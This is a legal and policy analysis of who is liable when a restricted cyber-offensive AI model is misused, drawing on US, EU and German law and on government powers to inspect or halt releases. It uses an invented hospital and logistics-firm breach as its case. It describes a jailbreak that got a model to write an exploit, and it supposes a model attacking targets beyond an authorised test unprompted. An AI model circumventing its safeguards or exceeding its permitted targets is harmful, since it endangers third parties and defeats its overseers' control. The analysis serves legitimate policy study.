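Suppose the firm gets past this obstacle. Its claims would then look like this:

| Defendant | What the firm would allege | Best defence | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The outsiders | They broke in deliberately | None on these facts | Liable, but perhaps impossible to find |
| The contractor | It shared the credential | It couldn't have known what the outsiders would do | Probably liable, but unlikely to have $40 million |
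| The partner | It let a contractor hold a credential that outsiders could use, and missed them for nine days | The contractor was independent, or the break-in came too early for monitoring to prevent it | The best target |
| The developer | It approved a partner with weak controls, or missed signs in its own logs | It vetted the partner and cut off access the day it heard | Probably not liable unless it ignored warnings |
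| A cloud host, if there was one | It missed unusual activity | It only ran the servers and had no duty to watch for misuse | Probably not liable |

The date of the break-in could change the outcome for the partner. If it happened on 2 March, a day after the outsiders got in, better monitoring might not have stopped it, and the firm would have to base its case on the partner's poor control of the credential. If it happened late on 10 March, the partner already knew about the outsiders but hadn't yet told the developer, and a jury would find that delay much harder to excuse.

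Suppose a jury does find the developer partly at fault and assigns 50 per cent of the blame to the outsiders, 25 per cent to the partner, 15 per cent to the contractor, 5 per cent to the developer and 5 per cent to the firm itself for poor security. The firm's own share reduces its award to $38 million. In California, each defendant is liable for a victim's entire economic loss, so the firm could collect all $38 million from the developer.

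The developer could then seek contributions from the others. If the outsiders cannot be found and the contractor is bankrupt, the partner and developer would normally divide the $38 million in proportion to their blame. The partner would bear about $31.7 million and the developer about $6.3 million, unless their contract divides the loss differently. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe $2 million and the partner $10 million, so the firm would recover only $12 million of its $40 million.

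If the model had instead attacked the firm during the partner's authorised test without being told to, there would be no criminals to take half the blame, but the firm also couldn't point to a shared password as evidence of carelessness. It would have to find fault with the test. For example, it could argue that the partner left out the deployment prompt that keeps the model within its permitted targets, or that the developer knew the model went beyond those targets without the prompt and didn't warn its partners.

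## Who pays in the European Union

In the invented case, a break-in costs a German hospital €8 million and seriously harms two of its patients. The patients can use the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective software even if they took every care. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital has to prove under German law that a company was at fault.

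### Software as a product

The directive replaces one from 1985, which lawmakers wrote with physical goods in mind. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. Information isn't a product, so a developer might argue that a model's weights, being a file of numbers, aren't one either. This argument looks weak when the developer runs the model itself and sells access, because the directive expressly includes software supplied as a service.

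The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products, including all the restricted models released by November 2026, stay under the old rules. The developer in the invented case began its release on 1 February 2027, so the new rules apply to it.

The cut-off date is harder to apply to a hosted model than to a physical product. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules treats each individual item as placed on the market separately, but customers of a hosted model don't receive individual copies. If a partner gets access in January 2027 to a model that others have used since October 2026, a court could treat either date as the one when the model was placed on the market.

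An update that substantially modifies an older model can also bring it under the new rules. Unless product safety law sets another test, an update counts as substantial only if it changes the model's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and makes the hazard different or greater. Removing most of a model's refusals might qualify, unless the developer planned this from the start.

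Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If another member state hasn't done the same, a victim there can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The courts would have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed, and the victim might have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

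### Which companies are liable

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which for a restricted model is the developer. If a partner builds the model into its own product and a defect in the model makes that product unsafe, the victim can claim from both the partner and the developer.

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable too. A cloud host that brings an American model to European customers might count as its importer. The AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, so a victim could argue that this representative must pay. A&O Shearman reports that Germany's parliament has asked the government to consider making such representatives carry insurance.

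A partner that only uses the model isn't liable under the directive, however careless it is. It would become a manufacturer if it substantially modified the model outside the developer's control and then put the modified model into service.

Under the new directive, neither a contract nor national law can limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person. Germany's 1989 act caps total compensation for injuries from the same defect at €85 million, which the directive doesn't allow.

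### Models with few customers or none

A developer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service. The directive defines placing on the market in much the same way as the AI Act, so a restricted release with European partners normally counts, even if they pay nothing.

As under the AI Act, the answer is less certain when a developer describes the release as testing. Giving a model to a government evaluator may not count as a commercial supply.

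Putting a product into service means using it commercially in the EU for the first time when it isn't yet on the market. This could cover a developer's internal use, so if staff in Dublin worked with an unreleased model, the developer might be liable for injuries it caused. The directive wouldn't apply to a model the developer ran only in California, even if the model escaped and injured someone in Germany.

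### When a model is defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its design, its instructions, how people can be expected to use it and whether it can learn new behaviour after release.

If a model attacked a hospital without being told to, while a partner was running an authorised test of something else, the model would probably be defective. The preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

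Criminal use is much harder to fit into the definition. The preamble describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and hacking a hospital's network isn't lawful. The developer would argue that its model did what any hacking tool does when a criminal uses it.

The patients would do better to argue that the defect was in the access controls. They could say that a hacking model is less safe than the public may expect if a shared password is enough to let strangers use it. The developer's publicity would help the patients, because courts consider how a manufacturer presents its product, and this developer had told the public that only vetted organisations could use the model. The developer would reply that its controls worked as designed and that a contractor gave the password away. A court could reasonably decide either way.

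If the patients win that argument, the outsiders' crime doesn't reduce the developer's liability. The directive bars reducing liability on the ground that a third party contributed to the damage, and its preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security flaw.

A developer's changes after an incident matter more in the EU than in California. If the developer cuts the number of partners from 60 to 10, a court may consider this when deciding whether the model was defective, but the cut doesn't create a presumption that it was. A better later version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective, so GPT-5.6-Cyber wouldn't be defective just because GPT-6 Cyber had stronger results at staying within its permitted targets.

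### Getting evidence from the developer

The patients must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once they present enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the developer has to compile for the purpose. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes that the model was defective.

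Germany goes further and lets courts order disclosure from companies that aren't being sued, so the patients could ask for the cloud host's logs. These companies may withhold their own trade secrets but face penalties if they refuse to disclose other evidence. At a hearing in April, the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that the German parliament had the power to add such a rule, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). But the directive's preamble lists disclosure by third parties among the matters it doesn't regulate, which supports the German rule.

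The German act also allows an independent expert to examine sensitive material such as source code and training data. At first, only the other side's lawyers may see the results. A developer will therefore find it harder to argue that secrecy prevents any examination of its model.

Victims can use these rules only after they have sued. The German consumer federation wanted victims to have a right to information before suing. Wagner saw little need for one, because a defendant with good evidence has a reason to show it early and deter a hopeless suit. That reasoning doesn't apply to victims who can't tell whom to sue because they don't know which developer's model the attackers used.

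The court also presumes a defect if the model did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court presumes causation if the defect typically causes that kind of damage.

A broader rule applies in technically complex cases. If proof would still be excessively difficult after disclosure, the patients need to show only that a defect, or its link to their injuries, is likely. They don't have to explain how the model works. This significantly lowers the standard of proof in Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

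### The developer's defences

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. This defence is of little use to a developer that hosts its model, because it doesn't cover defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control.

A developer might instead argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the developer knew, and it covers the whole period in which the developer controls the product. Weil's point that developers can't verify how a model will behave seems to support this defence. But by February 2027, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published accounts of models attacking systems outside their tests, so another developer would struggle to call that risk undiscoverable.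 Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product.

### Losses the directive doesn't cover

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and data that the owner doesn't use for work. If an attack ruins a laptop that a freelance designer uses for both work and personal tasks, she can claim for the laptop but not for her clients' files.

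Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify, though victims may be able to claim for them under other laws. A company can't claim for its own losses. An insurer that has paid an injured person can take over that person's claim, which matters in Germany because public health insurers pay for most treatment.

### Fault under German law

Companies have to rely mainly on section 823 of the German Civil Code. Under its first paragraph, anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another's body, health, property or similar rights must pay for the damage. German courts require whoever creates a danger to take reasonable precautions against it. This duty could apply to a developer that releases a hacking model and to a partner that holds the credentials for it.

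Like California law, section 823 generally excludes purely financial loss. In 1958 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to compensate a factory that had to stop production after an excavator cut a power cable. In 1964 it compensated a hatchery after a power cut spoiled the eggs in its incubator, because the eggs were property. Appeal courts have treated deleting data from a company's own drive as damage to property, so a hospital whose servers the intruders wiped has a much stronger claim than one that shut down its network as a precaution. An owner whose property is damaged can also claim the resulting lost profits.

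A company may not always have to prove that the developer was at fault. In 1968 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for a poultry farmer whose chickens had died after a vet gave them a contaminated vaccine. Because the vaccine was defective, its manufacturer had to prove that it hadn't been careless. A business harmed by a defective model could use the same rule against the developer, but it would first have to prove the defect without the directive's presumptions. The new disclosure rules don't apply to such claims either. German courts can order disclosure for these claims only in narrower circumstances, so a hospital may find it harder than its patients to get the developer's logs.

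### Using a breach of the AI Act

Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code makes a company liable if it intentionally or negligently breaches a law meant to protect individuals. The company can be liable for purely financial losses if the law was meant to prevent them. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect those models adequately against cyber threats. If Article 55 is a protective law and covers a hospital's financial interests, the hospital could recover its losses even if the intruders damaged nothing physical.

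No German court appears to have decided this. The hospital would argue that the AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer would answer that Article 55 deals with risks to society as a whole and leaves enforcement to the Commission. The developer has the better argument on the wording, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice has changed its position on a similar law. Until 2023, it didn't let buyers of diesel cars with illegal emissions software use EU vehicle approval rules in this way. It changed course after the EU's Court of Justice ruled that those rules protect individual buyers.

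A breach can also be evidence of carelessness under the first paragraph. If the AI Office found that a developer had ignored a known weakness in its access controls, a judge would probably give that finding considerable weight. A court could likewise use the voluntary Code of Practice as evidence of what careful developers do. In a patient's product liability claim, a breach of Article 55 creates a presumption of defect only if the court accepts the article as a product safety requirement, and whether courts will do so is also unsettled.

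### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate law for fault-based claims in September 2022. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* also describes a presumption that a company had breached its duty. Companies could have rebutted both presumptions.

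The proposal never had much support from governments, and in 2024 the revised Product Liability Directive added software to its scope. A study for Parliament in September 2024 recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and turning it into a wider regulation on software. In February 2025 the Commission instead announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The announcement followed a Paris speech in which US vice-president JD Vance criticised European AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American influence is possible but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

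Parliament's internal market committee called the proposed AI Liability Directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that it would have led to different rules across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her objection was reasonable because the proposal set only minimum standards. But without the directive, companies' claims depend on 27 national systems that don't share those minimum standards.

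The Commission's withdrawal of its AI liability proposal became official on 6 October 2025. The Commission had said it would consider a revised proposal or a different approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). In September 2026, four members of the European Parliament from different parties, including Benifei, called for an AI Liability Act, according to Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*.

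Parliament debated the question on 22 October. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the withdrawal and said that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. Benifei had objected that fines under the AI Act don't compensate victims. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law to cover testing and development as well. The centre-right opposed further regulation, and by late November there were no reports of a new Commission proposal.

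The withdrawn proposal might not have helped the hospital much. A general-purpose hacking model doesn't clearly fall into any of the AI Act's high-risk categories, so the disclosure rule might not have applied. The presumption of causation would have been more useful, but the proposal left national law to determine which losses a victim could recover.

### The hospital and its patients

Suppose that the hospital spent €2 million on repairing servers and restoring data, and lost €6 million in income from cancelled treatment. Leaving aside the outsiders, the possible defendants are these:

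| Claimant | Defendant | Basis of the claim | Prospects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | Maker of the remote-access software | Product Liability Directive | Strong if the maker released the software after 9 December 2026, because the security flaw is a clear defect |
| Patients | Developer | Product Liability Directive | Uncertain, because the access controls may not count as defective |
| Patients | Partner | Fault | Good if it controlled the credential carelessly |
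| Patients | Hospital | Fault, or breach of the treatment contract | Depends on its security and emergency plans |
| Hospital | Partner | Fault | Good if the intruders damaged servers or deleted data, otherwise poor |
| Hospital | Developer | Fault | Weak, because it cut off access the day it heard |
| Hospital | Maker of the remote-access software | Fault, or breach of contract if the hospital bought from it directly | Depends on the damage and the contract |

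The patients can recover lost earnings, the cost of care and compensation for pain and suffering. Their health insurers can claim back what they paid for treatment. A patient can collect the whole amount from any liable company, as with economic losses in California. The hospital's carelessness doesn't reduce what the patients can recover from the developer or the software maker.

It does reduce the hospital's own claim. If the intruders wiped its servers and a court assigned it a quarter of the blame for leaving a known flaw unrepaired, the hospital could recover €6 million of its €8 million from the partner. If the intruders damaged nothing and the hospital shut down its network as a precaution, it would probably recover nothing under the first paragraph of section 823.

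The hospital could also face claims from everyone whose records the intruders saw. Under EU data protection law, it would have to pay unless it had complied with the law's security requirements or could otherwise prove that it wasn't responsible. In a 2024 case about Facebook, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that losing control of personal data is itself a harm and suggested compensation of about €100 per person. At that rate, claims from 20,000 patients would cost the hospital another €2 million, and medical records might justify more.

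## Who can inspect, restrict or stop a restricted release

In the hypothetical case, the developer cut off the outsiders on 11 March 2027 but kept serving its other 59 partners. A government might want to test the model before the release continued, or to stop the release altogether. In the European Union, the AI Office has express powers to do both. No American agency has a general power of this kind, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline.

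### The White House's objection to wider access

The White House first tried to limit a restricted release without using any legal power. In late April 2026 it told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It was concerned about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing the additions with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

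The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that the White House and Anthropic had only recently begun to repair relations after Anthropic refused to give the military unconditional use of its software. That dispute makes it harder to tell how much of the White House's objection was about security.

No law required Anthropic to get permission before adding a customer. In June it added about 150 organisations, although the White House had opposed adding half as many.

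### The export-control directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners.

At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off access for all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time.

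Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) that the government feared the same method would give anyone the abilities of Mythos.

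When Anthropic later repeated the exercise in its own tests with other models, every one it tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who reviewed the findings also thought ordinary defenders would make the same requests. If they are right, the directive removed a widely used product but left attackers able to write the exploit.

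The directive covered only the two new models. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations to Glasswing, and some of them could still use Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. It isn't clear whether all of them could, as The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* names only two companies that confirmed they still had access, Dragos and Cisco. The public had therefore lost a model with strong safeguards, while some companies kept one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

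### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It binds one company and takes effect without a public announcement.

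Both provisions require an export. Under American law, releasing technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But somebody who uses Mythos 5 over the internet sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology.

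The department's past advice supports that view. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let the department control remote access, which suggests that it can't do so now.

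The department's best reply is that access to Mythos 5's answers might amount to access to the technology if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on them, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the finished program, yet the regulations don't count giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

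The military-intelligence provision also fits the directive badly, because it concerns particular countries, while the directive applied to every foreign national, including Canadians who used Fable 5 for spreadsheets. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was less critical and found the legal authority plausible. He has also raised the possibility that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if people need them to develop controlled items. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, so it didn't use this argument.

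The government would have a much stronger case if a developer let a foreign partner run a copy of the weights on the partner's servers. The weights are the technology, so transferring them is probably an export under any interpretation of the rules.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the directive on 18 June in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before any control on an emerging technology. They also asked whether the department had tested other developers' models against the same standard and what would persuade it to lift the restriction.

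On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the directive down. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether they were lawful. The next developer to receive such a letter could make the same arguments but might have no ruling to rely on.

### How the directive ended

On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees. In practice the partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access to Mythos 5, but the letter did not exempt anyone from the restriction on Fable 5.

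OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a small group of partners, after the White House asked it to limit the launch. The administration approved each partner individually, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI complied but said it didn't want this kind of government process to become "the long-term default".

The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see what justified an order with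 90 minutes' notice.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give government evaluators early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
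- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) warns that the terms deserve careful scrutiny although the immediate crisis has passed. The department got these concessions without winning in court, and it could send another letter.

This power can't fully stop a restricted release because it applies only to foreign nationals, so American citizens and permanent residents can keep using the model. Anthropic had to shut down Fable 5 completely because it didn't know who its hundreds of millions of users were. But a developer with 60 partners and 25 named users at each could check 1,500 passports and keep serving the Americans. The power also doesn't entitle the government to examine the model.

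### Federal testing and the FTC

Under the voluntary review that President Trump ordered on 2 June, developers can share their most advanced models with the government for 30 days of vetting, according to CEPA. HSF Kramer doubts in *License to model* (2026) that the review is truly voluntary, because the government can threaten a company with export controls. The directive against Anthropic came ten days after the order.

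CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers, but it can't require a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The government also influences who gets access without a statute, because Anthropic now involves it in reviewing applicants for Specialized Access. Ted Lieu, one of the four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick, argues for a legal shutdown power in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

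The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has stronger powers to investigate. It can demand documents and sworn answers from companies and act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh that injury. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

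The FTC doesn't license models. To stop a release against the developer's will, it would have to bring a case and obtain an order. Deception is probably the easier claim. If a developer told customers that it vetted every partner but approved some without checking them, the FTC could use that statement as evidence. It would have a harder case against a developer that described its weak controls honestly.

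### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

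The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't let the government inspect a model or stop a release. A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the terms might face a deception claim from the FTC, but that would punish the false advertising without making the company hire an auditor. The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor.

### State audit laws

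Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have outside audits from 1 January 2028. An audit could reveal that a developer had promised to check every partner's security and then skipped the checks. But an audit would be a slow way to deal with an incident, and the developer hires the auditor. The act lets the state impose penalties but does not expressly let it block a release.

Governor Newsom has signed two California laws on outside checks of AI. AB 1405 creates a state enrolment system and rules of conduct for auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI models. These laws could make audits more trustworthy, but neither appears to let an auditor or the state halt a restricted release.

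A state would need a court order to stop a restricted release. Florida and California are already seeking court orders against OpenAI. A state attorney general could seek a similar order against a restricted release, but would have to prove a breach of some other law to get it.

### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission exercises its powers over general-purpose models through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to do the following:

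| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request information (Article 91) | To check whether the developer complies with the AI Act | Documents and any further information needed |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Access to the model, including its source code |
| Require measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | Compliance with the Act, reduction of a serious systemic risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
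| Impose a fine (Article 101) | When the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or refuses one of the demands above | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so the developer doesn't control who tests it. A scientific panel that advises the AI Office can also prompt an investigation by warning the office of a specific risk.

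Recalling a hosted model would mean cutting off its European customers. The Commission can't do this itself, but a developer that refused would risk a large fine. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, while California's penalty for failing to report an incident is at most $1 million. A fine might not stop a very profitable release quickly, because the developer has a right to be heard first and can challenge the decision in court.

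The AI Office sent its first two sets of formal requests for information in August. Mondaq dates them to the 29th, a Saturday, but other accounts differ. The first set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name that set's recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

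The office may have more power over a finished product than over the model inside it. According to Mondaq, it can inspect a company's premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system that the company built on its own model. Articles 91 to 93 do not give it these powers over the models themselves. The office might therefore be able to inspect a developer's premises if the developer supplies a restricted model only through its own security product, but it has to rely on documents and testing if the developer gives partners direct access to the model.

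All these powers apply only where the AI Act does. CMS thought the original Glasswing release probably counted as pre-market testing. If so, the AI Office could not have used these powers to examine Mythos Preview. The Office also cannot make a developer accept a particular organisation as a partner.

### Europe's attempts to get Mythos

In April, European authorities knew almost nothing about Mythos Preview beyond what Anthropic chose to tell them. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about the model, and only Germany's confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The German agency hadn't been able to test the model. The AI Office had regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but nobody would say whether it had access. The UK institute had already tested the model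 and published its results.

In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Glasswing. *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*, from the Hungarian site HWSW, reported that OpenAI had by then been working with the EU for about a month to give trusted organisations its defensive cyber tools. HWSW adds that Anthropic had to ask the US government for special permission, so the delay wasn't entirely its choice.

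ENISA didn't get access to Mythos in June, despite reports that it had. Anthropic and the EU spent the summer arguing over the type and scope of access, and the American directive made the negotiations harder. On 10 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did the UK institute, according to Bloomberg's source.

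ENISA helps Europe defend its networks and can't order a developer to do anything, so its access doesn't replace an evaluation by the AI Office. The AI Office could have demanded access from 2 August if Mythos 5 was on the EU market, but Bloomberg describes only negotiations.

A formal demand for access could also conflict with American law. Most of the AI Office's staff are foreign nationals under that law, so under the American directive in force in June, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let them test Mythos 5. If the US government issued a similar directive, a developer could face a European fine for refusing access and an American penalty for granting it.

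### Who should choose the testers

A restricted release reduces the number of people who can misuse a model or lose a password, but also the number who can check the developer's claims about it. Anyone can try to get around Fable 5's safeguards and report the result through a programme Anthropic runs with the security company HackerOne. Only organisations that Anthropic has admitted can use Mythos 5, so claims about it are much harder to check.

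Developers have a good security argument for keeping control, because each additional tester is another possible source of leaks. The April breach of Mythos Preview reportedly began with an evaluation contractor's credentials. A developer also knows its model better than a government does and can close an account within minutes.

The June directive gave developers a second argument. The government acted on a single report without explaining its evidence, and in doing so disabled a tool that security teams were using. CEPA concluded that the order hurt cyber defenders. The R Street Institute fears that American AI companies will face a "kill-switch" whenever somebody finds a vulnerability, although all software has vulnerabilities. A government that approves customers one by one could also favour its political allies.

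A developer has money and a reputation at stake when it judges its own model. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Politico that he was deeply concerned that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle the risks of Mythos. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wants independent testing instead of companies' blog posts, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Later events have supported them. Anthropic wrongly told its models that they had no internet access, and OpenAI missed several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

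Voluntary access is also easy to lose. The UK institute tested the first Mythos model within days of its announcement, and by September it reportedly couldn't test the latest one. Its earlier findings may be of little use in assessing a version with different abilities.

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. In its June statement, it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The directive met none of those conditions, which is a reason to improve the procedure rather than leave every decision to the developer.

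A developer can reasonably decide which banks get its model, since it has to supervise them. It has a much weaker claim to decide whether a public evaluator may test the model, because the evaluator's job is to check the developer's work. Article 92 separates these two decisions, though this adds another set of credentials to protect. The AI Office still has to show that it can carry out these evaluations competently.

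### Stopping the release in the invented case

By 15 March 2027, the developer knows that outsiders used its model to attack a logistics firm and a hospital. Suppose that it refuses to pause the release for its remaining partners. Public bodies would have these options:

| Body | What it could do | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Commerce Department | Require a licence before foreign nationals use the model | Its authority is doubtful, and American users could continue |
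| CAISI | Test the model and its safeguards | The developer has to agree |
| FTC | Demand documents, then seek an order | It would have to prove a deceptive or unfair practice |
| California's attorney general | Ask a court to restrict the release | The misuse came through one partner, which the developer has already cut off |
| Illinois | Nothing through an audit | Compulsory audits begin in 2028 |
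| AI Office | Demand information, test the model and require the developer to withdraw it in the EU | It would need time to justify a withdrawal, which wouldn't affect partners elsewhere |

The AI Office has the clearest authority, but it would probably begin by asking how the developer checks its partners' credentials. A full withdrawal would be hard to justify if the developer had closed the only compromised account and the other partners were using the model to repair their software. It would be much easier to justify if the developer couldn't show that the other 59 accounts were secure.

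## Proposals on liability and insurance

In the hypothetical case, a developer that had taken reasonable care would probably owe the logistics firm nothing, and the partner might not have $40 million. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who sees proof of fault as the main obstacle to a suit over Hugging Face, would hold developers liable even when they were careful. Industry groups want developers to remain liable only when they were careless, and OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from claims over the largest disasters. Under any of these rules, an injured party can collect only what the defendant or its insurer can pay.

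### Strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should treat the development of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity. American law uses this term for uncommon activities that carry a significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone involved is careful. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite, for example, has to pay for a neighbour's injuries even if they took every precaution.

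Weil objects that courts examine too few of a defendant's decisions in negligence cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needed to be so large. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all. A strictly liable developer has to consider that question itself, because it pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care.

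The analogy fits restricted models better than ordinary chatbots. Few companies build models that can break into computers, and Anthropic has said publicly that it lacked safeguards strong enough for general release.

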